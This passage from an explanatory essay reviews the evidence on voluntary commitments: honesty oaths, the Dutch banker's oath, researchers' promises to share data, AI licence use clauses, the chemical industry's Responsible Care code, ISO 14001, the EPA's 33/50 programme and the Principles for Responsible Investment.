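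The game's instructions were also unusually blunt. They called a false message a lie, because the oath had worked much better with that wording in an earlier experiment by members of the same group. In that experiment, the oath reduced selfish lies from 35.7% to 16.7% with the blunt wording, but only from 41.7% to 36.7% with neutral wording. Real forms and workplaces rarely use such blunt language, so the effect on the future managers is probably near the upper end of what an oath can achieve.

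### Tax forms and the Dutch banker's oath

There is less evidence from outside the laboratory, and it is less encouraging. Kristal and colleagues describe three government trials. In one, a local authority in the United Kingdom compared a signature at the top of a tax form with one at the bottom and found no significant difference. In another, Guatemalan officials added a signature prompt to the pop-up window that taxpayers had to complete before filling in their return, and it had no effect. Both groups of taxpayers still signed at the end, so this trial tested only the effect of adding a second signature.

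Only the third trial compared a signature prompt with none. In the United States, sellers of goods and services who had to sign at the start of a form declared higher median sales to the government than sellers whose form had no signature prompt. The public report gave no further statistics, so readers can't tell how large or certain the effect was. Zickfeld and colleagues acknowledge that field studies of exam cheating and insurance fraud have also produced mixed or null results.

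Since 1 January 2015, Dutch law has required everyone who works in the financial sector to take and sign the banker's oath at a ceremony that their employer arranges. They swear, among other things, to "make the customer's interests central" when they balance the interests of customers, shareholders, employees and society. The oath is not purely non-binding, because employees answer personally for breaches and an independent foundation enforces disciplinary rules.

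Weitzel and Kirchler (2022), in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, tested the oath by sending 51 professional auditors, posing as customers, to 201 branches of two large Dutch banks. Each auditor said they wanted to buy a car for €8,000 and might take out a loan, although they had €12,000 in savings and no plans for the money. A Dutch institute for household finance recommended that someone in this position keep about €3,800 in reserve, which would leave enough to pay for the car. Since loans also cost more in interest than savings earn, good advice was to use the savings.

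The researchers randomly assigned the visits to three scripts. In the first, the customer asked only for advice, and 46.3% of advisers favoured the loan. In the second, the customer first said they had heard of the banker's oath and asked what it was for, and 29.9% of advisers favoured the loan. In the third, the customer complained that their own bank cared more about profits than clients and asked how this bank protected its customers' interests. This question did not significantly change the share who favoured the loan, so mentioning the oath seems to have done more than make advisers think about customers.

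This is the most realistic experiment on oaths, because the advisers were doing their normal job and did not know anyone was studying them. But there were only about 67 advisers in each group, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from nearly zero to 33 points. The advisers also had another reason to be careful, since a customer who asked about the oath might know that bankers can face discipline for breaking it, and might complain. The question about customers' interests would have raised that worry less.

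All of the advisers had already taken the oath, including the 46.3% who favoured the loan when nobody mentioned the oath, so the experiment measured the effect of a reminder. It cannot show whether the oath itself improved anything, because the law requires everyone in the sector to take it, leaving no unsworn Dutch bankers for comparison. If the reminder worked by bringing the oath to mind, many advisers were probably not thinking about it on an ordinary day.

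Weitzel and Kirchler asked 122 Dutch experts in financial regulation and policy to predict the results before they were known. The experts expected more from the oath than the study found. They thought that 63.1% of advisers would favour the loan without a reminder, and that both questions would improve the advice. A sample of 502 working people made more accurate predictions. The experts' optimism about the oath is a reason for caution when officials propose similar oaths elsewhere.

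### Who refuses an oath

Selection hardly matters in most of these experiments, because almost nobody refuses. All 63 future managers who were offered an oath signed it. They and the crowd workers also promised to be honest before they knew that lying would pay.

Jacquemet and colleagues asked the crowd workers who had not sworn beforehand whether they would swear, after reporting their coin flips, that the number was true. They made clear that the workers would receive the money either way. About 10% refused. Of those who refused, 62.3% had claimed ten heads, compared with 12.8% of those who swore.

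That gap of about 50 percentage points is entirely due to selection, because the workers had already submitted their reports and the oath could not change them. Someone who saw only the final figures might have concluded that the oath made people honest. When the same researchers asked for the oath first and compared randomly chosen groups, the difference was about 5 points.

Companies that sign public pledges are more like the workers who took the oath afterwards, because they usually know what they are already doing and roughly how much keeping the promise will cost.

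The experiments tested whether people lied minutes after swearing an oath themselves, so they provide little evidence about company pledges that run for years and that other people have to carry out. The most effective oath in the megastudy named a single act that followed almost immediately. An employer could copy this by asking staff to confirm a specific figure each time they report one, and IESE Insight recommends something similar for information that is hard to verify.

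## Researchers who promise to share data in order to be published

An honesty oath usually covers something the signer does a few minutes later, but scientific journals ask authors for a promise they may not have to keep for years. Many journals require a data availability statement, a sentence or two about where readers can find the data behind the article. Authors can often meet this requirement by writing that the data are available "on reasonable request". This is a clear example of a gated commitment, since the author makes the promise in order to be published, and anyone can test it later by emailing to ask for the data.

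### What happens when someone asks

Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022), in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, checked whether researchers kept their promises to share data, using every article that the open-access publisher BioMed Central published in January 2019. Of 3,416 articles with a data sharing statement, 1,792 said in some form that the authors would supply data on request. Two years later, the researchers emailed all 1,792 corresponding authors and sent a reminder to those who did not answer. Gabelica's doctoral thesis, *Data sharing practices among authors of biomedical publications* (2021), gives the full results. Only 254 authors replied, and 123, about 7% of those emailed, sent the data they had promised, 118 of them in a form that another researcher could analyse.

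Savage and Vickers (2009), in *Empirical Study of Data Sharing by Authors Publishing in PLoS Journals*, had already tested a stricter rule. The Public Library of Science (PLoS) made publication "conditional upon the agreement of authors" to share their data with other researchers. Savage and Vickers asked ten authors for their data and received one dataset. Four authors refused, and all four still refused after Vickers, who sat on the editorial board of another PLoS journal, reminded them of the rule. Ten requests are too few to estimate a compliance rate, but if even half of all authors complied, the chance of receiving one dataset or none would be only about 1%.

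In the largest test, *Causal evidence of racial and institutional biases in accessing paywalled articles*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2025) sent emails in the names of invented PhD students, requesting the data for 16,000 papers whose data were available on request. Of the 13,503 emails that arrived, 1,813 got a real reply, and 94.5% of those replies provided the data or forwarded the request. About 13% of the delivered requests therefore succeeded.

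Smaller tests have had better results. *Has open data arrived at the British Medical Journal (BMJ)?* reports on 38 requests sent to *BMJ* authors who had declared their data available. *Handling Open Research Data within the Max Planck Society* (2024) covers 84 papers from a large German research organisation, and *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) covers 35 datasets about how students learn. For *Mandated data archiving greatly improves access to research data*, Vines, Andrew and colleagues (2013) wrote to the researchers behind 57 population genetics papers in journals whose policies called for data sharing.

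| Test | Requests | Datasets supplied | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabelica | 1,792 | 123 | 7% |
| Savage and Vickers | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 13,503 | about 1,713 | 13% |
| *Has open data arrived at the British Medical Journal (BMJ)?* | 38 | 6 | 16% |
| *Handling Open Research Data within the Max Planck Society* | 84 | about 17 | 20% |
| *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* | 35 | 18 | 51% |
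| Vines and colleagues | 57 | 34 | 60% |

Some of this spread comes from how the researchers asked. Vines and colleagues needed the data for a real reanalysis, wrote up to three times to both the corresponding and the senior author, and asked for a simple table of genetic markers from a recent paper. Gabelica's team did not plan to use the data, and one author refused for that reason. Ibrahim and colleagues gave some authors only a week to answer. They may have received much less data as a result, since only 10 of the 34 datasets that Vines and colleagues obtained arrived within a week. A colleague with a genuine use for the data will probably succeed more than 7% of the time, but even in the most successful of these tests, two in five requests failed.

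In a newer study from medicine, *Data sharing statements*, Archer, Barks and colleagues (2025) report that only 31% of authors who had promised data on request "ultimately provided access". They had emailed 419 authors, and the 31% is 43 of the 137 who replied, or 10% of everyone they asked. None of the 43 provided any data, because the email only asked whether they were able and willing to share. Another 49 said they would share if certain conditions were met.

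### Authors who promised and authors who did not

Even if few authors keep a promise to share data, the promise may have had an effect, because authors who promised nothing might share even less. Gabelica's thesis compares the two groups, using an earlier study in which he asked for the data behind 619 clinical trials in anaesthesiology journals. Only 24 of the trials had a statement about sharing. One of those 24 authors sent data (4%), as did 23 of the other 595 (also 4%). Willing authors are presumably more likely to volunteer a statement, so the first group should have shared more often even if the statements had no effect. But with only 24 promises, the true rate among authors who made one could be as high as about 21%.

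In *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals*, Bergeat, Lombard and colleagues (2022) compared surgical trials from before and after a group of leading medical journals began to require data-sharing statements. They obtained data for 2 of 65 trials from before the policy and 2 of 65 from after it. But the policy had little chance to work, because only 11 of the later trials carried a statement, and six of those said that the data were not available. The other five offered data on request, but none of their authors answered.

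### Checking before publication

Vines and colleagues also tested a different arrangement, in which authors hand over their data before publication. They collected 229 papers that used the same genetics program, so that the data would be of one type, and looked for the data online. Four of the journals had no archiving policy, four encouraged archiving, and four required authors to put their data in a public archive as a condition of publication. Two of the journals that required archiving also required a statement in the manuscript of where the data were.

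The results are in odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not). The last column converts them into percentages, assuming that 3% of papers have data online when there is no policy.

| Journal's policy | Odds of finding data online, compared with no policy | 95% confidence interval | Share online if 3% without a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages archiving | 3.6 times | 0.96 to 13.6 | 10% |
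| Requires archiving | 17 times | 3.7 to 79.6 | 34% |
| Requires archiving and a statement of where the data are | 974 times | 98 to 9,699 | 97% |

The figure of 974 is very imprecise, but even the low end of its range is above the high end of the range for a requirement without a statement. Chance could explain the small effect of encouragement. One of the journals that encouraged sharing, *PLoS One*, had a policy of more than 1,000 words, and 11% of its papers had data online.

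The journals that required archiving were also more prestigious, which might have attracted more careful authors. Vines and colleagues therefore looked at papers that three of these journals published in 2010, the year before the requirement began, when their prestige was much the same. None of the 27 eligible papers had archived data. Some reluctant authors may have submitted their work elsewhere once the rule began, so selection could still explain part of the change. It is unlikely to explain most of it, because nobody in the sample had archived data without the rule.

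So a data availability statement accompanied both the best result in this literature and one of the worst. Some statements link to a dataset the author says is already archived, and an editor can open the link before accepting the paper. An offer to share data on request is a promise to act after publication, when the author already has the only thing they wanted from the journal. The author then loses almost nothing by breaking the promise, and in the earlier model of signing, a large benefit does not make up for so small a loss.

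*Report on reproducibility in condensed matter physics* (2025) describes the same loss of leverage after acceptance. Editors rarely help other researchers get data from authors, even when the journal's own policy obliges authors to cooperate, and some hesitate even to forward a request. *Promised Data Unavailable?*, by the psychologist Nuijten, gives an example. The researchers who ran a trial published in 2023 had promised to upload their data to a named university's repository once the journal accepted the paper, and to give others access "for any purpose" 12 months after publication. Nuijten's group wanted to check the trial's results and wrote to them repeatedly for nine months, but got no answer. The journal, *JAMA Psychiatry*, replied that it encourages sharing but does not mandate it, and that there was "nothing the journal can do".

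*Data Access for the Open Access Literature* sets out the policy PLOS introduced in March 2014, which makes refusal to share data a ground for rejecting a paper. If problems emerge after publication, PLOS may issue a correction, contact the author's employer or, in extreme cases, retract the article. Yet Nuijten recalls that in a 2017 study she and her colleagues found no data for 29% of the PLOS articles that had promised them. Even a statement that the data are already available can be false, and this can go unnoticed if nobody opens the link.

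Journals reliably get what they check for. Archer and colleagues found a data-sharing statement in 96% of clinical articles in *Circulation*, which required one, and in 6% of those in the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology*, which had no policy. Even a requirement does little if editors don't enforce it. *Annals of Emergency Medicine* required a statement, but 5% of its articles met the requirement.

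Early archiving also helps authors who mean well. They prepare the files while they still remember what the columns mean, and the data stay available even if they later change jobs or lose a laptop. Some of the improvement that Vines and colleagues measured therefore has nothing to do with honesty. The cost is modest. Vines and colleagues cite an estimate that Dryad, an archive many biologists use, costs about $400,000 a year to run while adding 10,000 datasets, or about $40 per dataset.

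At least one journal, the *Journal of Statistics and Data Science Education*, generally does not accept "share upon request", according to its *Guidelines and Best Practices to Share Deidentified Data and Code* (2024). Authors who cannot publish their data must ask the editor for a waiver and explain why. This also means that authors must address privacy before publication, rather than when someone later asks for the data.

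Checking early works here because the data exist before the researcher needs to be published. Someone who promises to behave well for the next ten years has nothing comparable to hand over in advance.

### Lost files or unwilling authors

Authors can have good reasons for not sending data. In Gabelica's larger study, 77 emails bounced. Of the authors who replied without sending data, 14 said patients' consent or an ethics committee did not allow it, 12 no longer had access to the data, six said the data belonged to someone else and four worried about privacy. Taken at face value, these reasons account for about 6% of the 1,792 requests.

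Other replies were less convincing. Ten authors asked the researchers to sign a confidentiality or data transfer agreement, then stopped answering once they received the signed copy. Another 23 asked for more information about the study and did not reply after getting it. Two wanted payment, and one asked, "What advantage will I get from sharing?"

But 82% of authors never replied, and their silence is hard to interpret. Some had probably moved, and some messages must have gone to spam. Tracking by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that recipients opened only about half of the emails that reached them. Roughly three quarters of those who opened one sent no real reply.

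The same experiment offers better evidence of unwillingness, because the researchers randomly assigned the supposed sender of each email. Requests that appeared to come from a white English student got replies 14.7% of the time, compared with 12.1% for a Black South African student. Lost files and privacy rules should have been equally common in both groups, so they cannot explain the difference. Some authors must have decided whether to answer based on who was asking. But the 2.6-point gap is little help in estimating how many of the other authors who didn't reply could have sent the data.

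Authors with a good reason to withhold their data sometimes had no good reason to promise them. A consent form that forbids sharing, for example, existed before the author wrote the statement. The author could honestly have said that the data were not available, as 95 of the BioMed Central articles did. Archer and colleagues suggest that some authors claim to share because they fear that refusing would hurt their chances of publication. If so, the requirement leads some authors to make promises that they later break.

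### Accepting terms without reading them

Some authors may not know what they have agreed to. One who refused to share his data with Savage and Vickers apologised and said he had been unaware of the PLoS policy. He said he was not allowed to pass on the data and would have published elsewhere if he had known.

People who join online services seem to know even less about the terms they accept. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) invited 543 people to sign up for an invented social network called NameDrop. An average adult would have needed 15 to 17 minutes to read its terms of service, but participants spent 51 seconds on average, and 93% accepted. The privacy policy would have taken about half an hour to read, and 74% skipped it by choosing a "quick join" button.

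The terms said that NameDrop could share users' data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and that users would give up their first-born child in exchange for access. According to Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 98% of participants missed these clauses. Sovern, who quotes the clause about children in a blog post on the experiment, notes that it also covered future children, until 2050.

The participants were undergraduates in a communications class, and they may have assumed that nothing in a university study could harm them. People may also sensibly skip terms if they expect a court to throw out anything outrageous. But 51 seconds is too short to read even the ordinary clauses, so most participants can hardly have intended to keep them. The few who declined had spent about 90 seconds longer on the terms than those who accepted. In a later article, Obar partly blames service providers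 for designing sign-up screens that hurry people past the terms.

This explains only a little of what happens with research data. The researchers in Gabelica's study had put a short sentence about sharing into their own articles, where it would be hard to miss. But the publisher supplies model wording, and 42% of the articles used the standard offer of data on reasonable request. Some authors probably picked it as the quickest way to complete a form, without thinking about whether they would ever share their data.

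Similarly, people who download AI models often accept a licence that restricts how they may use them. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) examined 77 such clauses from seven licences and found that nearly all simply prohibit a particular use. A licence may be enforceable in court, but a developer cannot normally see what someone does with a downloaded copy. No published study appears to have measured whether users keep to these restrictions, and *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) argues that developers still lack the means to find out.

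The nearest evidence concerns whether the restrictions reach the user. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, into applications on the code-sharing site GitHub. In 35.5% of cases, the application's developers had released it under permissive terms that dropped the model's restrictions. People who build on such an application may never see or agree to the original conditions.

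## The chemical industry's Responsible Care code

Chemical pollution in the United States is easier to track than compliance with an AI licence because it is on public record. Since 1987, American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every year, whether or not their owners have promised to pollute less. Researchers can therefore compare companies that signed the industry's code, Responsible Care, with companies that did not.

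### What the companies signed

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's own polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a company with clean plants could do little on its own to improve public opinion.

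The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Unusually for a commitment required for membership, most of the first signers were already members. They had joined for lobbying and other trade association services, and could avoid the code only by giving those up.

Members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what a company should have in place, such as a programme for reducing waste, but let it decide how much to reduce. The pollution prevention code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" and gave no figure. Such loose wording is easy to satisfy. King and Lenox point out that a company could do so by using less paper in its offices.

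Every year members assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by their chief executive. Before 2002 nobody outside the company had to check the report. The association said it would expel companies that persistently ignored the code, but King and Lenox report that it had never done so. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust rules were part of the reason, because they limit how far competitors may punish one another.

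### Ten years of emissions data

Scholars disagreed about whether such a code could work. Some thought informal pressure would be enough to make members cut pollution faster than non-members. They expected chief executives to avoid looking like laggards in front of their peers, engineers to learn better methods at the association's workshops, and companies to gradually come to see pollution as their responsibility. Others expected members to improve more slowly than non-members, because companies would join for the good name and then relax, knowing critics would leave them alone.

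King and Lenox tested these predictions with reports by 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous ones counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

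Companies whose plants emitted more than similar plants elsewhere were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, as were large, well-known companies. The worst polluters seem to have signed because they most needed a better reputation.

King and Lenox first compared members with non-members while controlling for size, visibility, pollution level and how far each company specialised in chemicals. Each year, members improved by 0.045 points less than non-members on the researchers' scale. The difference is about a ninth of the standard deviation of companies' yearly changes and is unlikely to be due to chance.

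They also used a fixed-effects model, which compares each company only with itself in other years and so removes any lasting differences between companies, including unmeasured ones. But only the few companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996 provide any information about the code in this model. The estimate was −0.070 and no longer statistically significant.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. The fixed-effects estimate is further below zero than the other, and it lost statistical significance only because it is much less precise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.01, so any benefit is likely to be very small. The same model applied to individual plants instead of companies gave an estimate of −0.009, with an interval from about −0.05 to 0.03. King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the code did harm and more confident that it had not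 made members improve faster, which seems right.

The data also covered the three years before the code, a baseline that most studies of voluntary promises lack. After 1990, the yearly improvement in non-members' emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. In the plant-level data, members' yearly improvement rose by 6 to 11 points, depending on the model, but non-members' rose by 13 to 19.

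King and Lenox suggest that the code may have turned critics' attention towards companies outside it. If so, Responsible Care reduced pollution mainly among companies that had not signed, which would make the code look worse when members are compared with non-members. But three years is a short baseline, and other explanations are possible. For example, members may have reported their emissions more fully at the start, or may already have made the easiest cuts.

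The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so an association that looked only at the trend could easily have credited its code for the decline.

### What a company's other plants reveal

In a later working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger were dissatisfied with both of these models because few companies had joined or left Responsible Care and some of the data on plants' output were poor. For example, a plant whose production had fallen by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. The researchers assembled their own data on 2,735 plants belonging to 1,523 companies between 1988 and 2001, and measured toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee.

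To correct for selection, the researchers needed a factor that made a company more likely to join but had no effect of its own on the plant they were studying. They looked for one at the company's other plants. Suppose Dow Chemical faces local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. It will have to cut pollution there anyway, so joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper. Because a company joins as a whole, Dow's plant in Louisiana also becomes a member's plant, although nothing else has changed there.

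To illustrate the estimate with invented numbers, suppose 70% of plants whose sister plants are under pressure belong to member companies, compared with 30% of plants whose sister plants are not. The first group cuts pollution by 6% and the second by 4%. Pressure on sister plants has raised membership by 40 percentage points and pollution cuts by 2 points, so membership itself must increase the cut by 2 ÷ 0.4 = 5 points.

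Companies with only one plant have no sister plants, so Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used three other predictors of membership for them: whether the company had belonged to the association before the code existed, whether it was a member in the previous year, and how many other plants in its branch of the industry belonged to members. They also used these predictors for the larger companies.

After this correction, members' plants had not reduced their pollution relative to similar plants elsewhere. The central estimate was a 5% increase, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. Even a 2% reduction would be small, but the estimate covers a single year with the previous year's pollution held constant, so modest reductions could still add up over time.

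Some of their estimates put members' pollution per employee 7 to 9% higher than that of comparable plants. Pollution per employee at the average plant was falling by about 6% a year, so joining would have offset at least a year of that decline. But these higher estimates come from splitting the period into shorter blocks, and they were significant only at the 10% level, which is weaker than the usual standard. When the two researchers enlarged the data to 3,278 plants for publication in 2013, their average estimate rose to about 15%. The estimates vary so much that they give little idea of the size of any harm, but no version of the study points to an average reduction in pollution.

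### Why members' pollution still fell faster

The raw figures seem to show the opposite. Between 1990 and 2000, pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year among members and 2.6% a year among non-members, or about 72% and 23% over the decade.

The likely explanation is that members had much more to cut. Over the period, their plants emitted on average about three times as much per employee as other plants. Very dirty plants often have cheap improvements left to make, and the Clean Air Act forced many of them to install better equipment in any case. A few very large polluters also dominate averages like these, so cuts at a handful of plants could lower the members' average even if most members did no better than similar companies outside the program. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger avoid this problem by comparing plants that had polluted about equally the year before.

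The dirtiest members may have benefited somewhat, perhaps because they had the most to learn from others. But the researchers estimated that the code significantly reduced pollution at only about 1% of participating plants. They also estimated that if all 884 plants outside the code in 1999 had joined, pollution per employee would have clearly risen at 377 and clearly fallen at 17.

Members' plants appeared to pollute roughly a quarter more than otherwise similar plants before the correction for selection, and 5% more after it. Most of the gap was therefore due to which firms signed the code, and this selection made the code look worse than it was.

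The correction is less reliable if events at one plant affect pollution at another, and they probably do. A company that has learned to run a cleaner plant in New Jersey will use some of that knowledge in Louisiana. But this would make the Louisiana plant cleaner just when the company was likely to join, so the code would look more effective than it was. This error therefore cannot explain why the researchers found no benefit. The error could also run the other way. A company under pressure in New Jersey might move its dirtiest work to Louisiana, or spend its whole budget for new equipment in New Jersey, and the code would then look less effective than it was.

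Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested their various predictors of membership and found that they led to compatible answers, but this test cannot detect a fault that all the predictors share. The other plants also contributed less than expected from the method, because few of their characteristics clearly predicted membership in the main estimate. Most of the predictive power came from membership in the previous year and from belonging to the association before 1989. Companies that have belonged for decades may differ from others in ways that also affect pollution. Leaving out the previous year's membership barely changed the estimates, which is reassuring, but made them less precise.

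Signing Responsible Care's promise to pollute less may have led companies to pollute more, though the increase itself is uncertain. One possible reason is that inspectors pay less attention to companies that have joined a voluntary programme. To support this idea, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite Innes and Sam's 2008 study of another such programme, the EPA's 33/50. Managers may also treat membership as a substitute for cleaning up. The data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

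### Outside certification

Both studies end before the association changed the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an article about Lenox's findings, the head of Responsible Care said the association was taking the criticism seriously. It had replaced the old codes with a management system and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders would verify. From 2005 it required all members to obtain certification from an independent auditor.

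If the lack of outside verification had been the main problem, members should have improved relative to non-members after 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, looked for such a change at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect either.

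These results suggest that adding an auditor is not enough to fix a weak code, though they do not prove that certification achieved nothing. The effect of an audit depends on what the auditor checks. The new rules required members to conform to a management standard, and a company can have excellent procedures for reducing waste without producing less of it. Journals that checked only for a data-sharing statement had the same problem.

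The original code may have done more to improve safety than to reduce pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, examined accidents at 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001, again correcting for selection. Li and her colleagues, in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, an earlier version of their paper, count this among the studies that found participants improved. This is plausible, since Bhopal was an accident and managers may have taken the safety codes more seriously. An accident at one company also hurts the others, which gives members a reason to press each other on safety even if nobody can fine them.

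### Paying for a good name

Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, reached a more favourable conclusion about a different programme. They think of voluntary programmes as clubs. A company can improve its conduct on its own, but often gets little credit because outsiders cannot see the improvement. If it joins a club with a good reputation, customers, neighbours and regulators can learn from its membership what they could not easily find out for themselves. If the reputation is worth more than the cost of following the club's rules, companies will do things they would not have done alone.

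A good name is not enough by itself, because a company may benefit from it and still ignore the rules, as some firms do in the earlier model of signing. Potoski and Prakash think outside audits help prevent this.

The programme they studied, ISO 14001, is a standard for environmental management that the International Organization for Standardization launched in 1996. A plant has to review its environmental practices, make a plan, assign responsibilities and set up a way of correcting problems. Like Responsible Care, the standard does not set limits on pollution. But setting up the system and paying an outsider to audit it cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per plant, and certified plants are then audited every year.

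Potoski and Prakash compared 151 certified US plants with 3,558 others. They measured how much of 2000 and 2001 each plant had spent out of compliance with air pollution rules. Certified plants were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a gap of only about one percentage point. After controlling for other differences and correcting for selection, the researchers estimated that certification reduced time out of compliance by 7.7 points. They describe this as about 25 days a year. In terms of the selection formula,

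−1.1 = −7.7 + 6.6

so certified plants would have been out of compliance about 19% of the time without the programme, considerably more than the others.

Some evidence suggests that troubled plants were more likely to seek certification. Plants with middling compliance records joined more often than those with perfect ones, though plants that were always out of compliance rarely joined. Plants that inspectors visited frequently also joined more often. Still, nearly all of the estimated effect comes from the statistical adjustment, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 14 points.

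The adjustment relies partly on the assumption that a plant's emissions affect its compliance only by influencing whether it seeks certification. Potoski and Prakash defend this by noting that US air rules mostly prescribe equipment and procedures, not amounts of pollution. But a large emitter may have more equipment that can go wrong, or a larger staff to maintain it, so the estimate could be too low or too high. The researchers report that the result held when they let emissions affect compliance directly, but the adjustment then depends on the assumed shape of the statistical model, which is also hard to verify.

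Complying with the rules is also different from polluting less. A plant can break the rules by failing to follow the procedures in its permit, which a management system is well suited to preventing. According to Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, a study of pulp and paper mills in Quebec found that ISO 14001 participants raised their pollution relative to others. The contrast with Responsible Care may therefore reflect what the researchers measured as much as how the programmes worked.

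The claim that the club's name makes the effort worthwhile rests mainly on interviews. All nine regulators who spoke to Potoski and Prakash regarded certification as a sign of some commitment. Only one of the three plant managers described it as a signal to consumers, although another said the plant flew an ISO 14001 flag. If the reputation mostly influences regulators, it could also lead them to scrutinize a company less, which is one of the proposed explanations for Responsible Care's disappointing results.

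### The 33/50 programme

Governments also run clubs of this kind. In 1991 the EPA invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Releases fell by much more than the target, and the programme came to be cited often as a success.

However, both goals used 1988 as the baseline, so any reductions that companies had made in the three years before the programme existed counted towards them. Other rules also applied to some of the chemicals. Morgenstern and Pizer, who edited a book of case studies on voluntary programmes, wrote in the environmental policy magazine Resources that the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act clearly caused part of the decline. Some companies had simply welcomed recognition for work already under way.

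Studies that compared participants with non-participants disagree. Khanna and Damon (1999) found that releases of the targeted chemicals fell significantly after companies joined. Gamper-Rabindran (2006) excluded two chemicals regulated by the Montreal Protocol and found that participation led to higher emissions. The exclusion is reasonable because companies had to phase out those two chemicals whether they joined or not. The result can reverse when two of the 17 chemicals are excluded, which suggests that the headline figures deserve little weight.

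Morgenstern and Pizer compared 33/50 with programmes on energy and climate in several countries. Estimates of the programmes' effects ranged from zero to 28%, with 33/50 at the top. Effects on energy use or greenhouse gas emissions were all below 10%, and typically about 5%. The German cement industry shows why a long baseline is useful. It promised in 1995 to use fuel more efficiently and did so, but it improved at about the same yearly rate as in the previous two decades.

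### Sanctions and informal pressure

King and Lenox took their results as evidence that informal pressure is too weak and that self-regulation probably needs explicit sanctions, administered by well-informed outsiders. Their study cannot establish this alone, because it covers only one programme, which had no sanctions. *Industry self-regulation and adverse selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) compares four trade association programmes across more than 4,000 companies. Programmes that had expelled members avoided attracting the more polluting companies, while those that had never expelled anyone did not. With only four programmes, this is suggestive at best, and it concerns who joins, not whether members then improve.

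The energy programmes are a reason not to expect too much from penalties. Denmark gave energy-intensive companies a tax rebate of nearly 100% if they signed an efficiency agreement, and they had to repay it all if they didn't comply. The estimated reductions were still only 2 to 8%. Morgenstern and Pizer concluded that stronger incentives brought in many more participants but only slightly increased the effect on each one. The agreements may have required too little, since a penalty can only make companies do what they promised.

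A trade association also has reasons to avoid being strict. Companies created Responsible Care to repair the industry's reputation, and it may have succeeded. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that the harm one chemical company's accident did to other companies increased after a major crisis in the industry and decreased once the industry had formed Responsible Care. Each member could benefit from this without cutting its own emissions any faster. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) describe the Bhopal disaster as the "stick" behind the programme, and that pressure presumably weakens as the public forgets the disaster.

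King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with American nuclear power, where companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The institute twice passed its assessment to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. An operator that ignored its peers knew that they could turn to a regulator with the power to close its plant. Other industries could not easily copy the arrangement, because it involved few companies and they competed less than chemical companies do.

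## Investors, banks and companies that sign public principles

Chemical companies mostly shared the reputational benefit of Responsible Care with the rest of their industry. Investment firms and banks that sign public principles can benefit individually, by winning new clients or a better rating for example, and researchers can measure these gains. Researchers can also see much of what these signers do afterwards, because American mutual funds disclose their shareholdings and euro-area banks report their loans to the European Central Bank.

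### The Principles for Responsible Investment

In 2005 Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General of the United Nations, invited a group of large investors to draw up the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), which were launched in 2006. Signers promise to consider environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues when they choose investments, and to act on them as shareholders. They also promise to ask companies for information on these issues, promote the principles, work with other signers and report on their own progress. The principles do not oblige signers to buy or sell anything. Gibson Brandon, Glossner and colleagues (2022), in *Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?*, put the signers' combined assets at more than $120 trillion at the end of 2021. Some of that money is probably counted twice, since both pension funds and the managers they hire can sign.

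A senior executive signs for the whole firm, which pays a small annual fee. Since 2014, signers have also had to complete a yearly survey about how they invest (Ceccarelli, Glossner and Homanen, 2022). The PRI assesses the answers, but outsiders can see its report only if the signer agrees.

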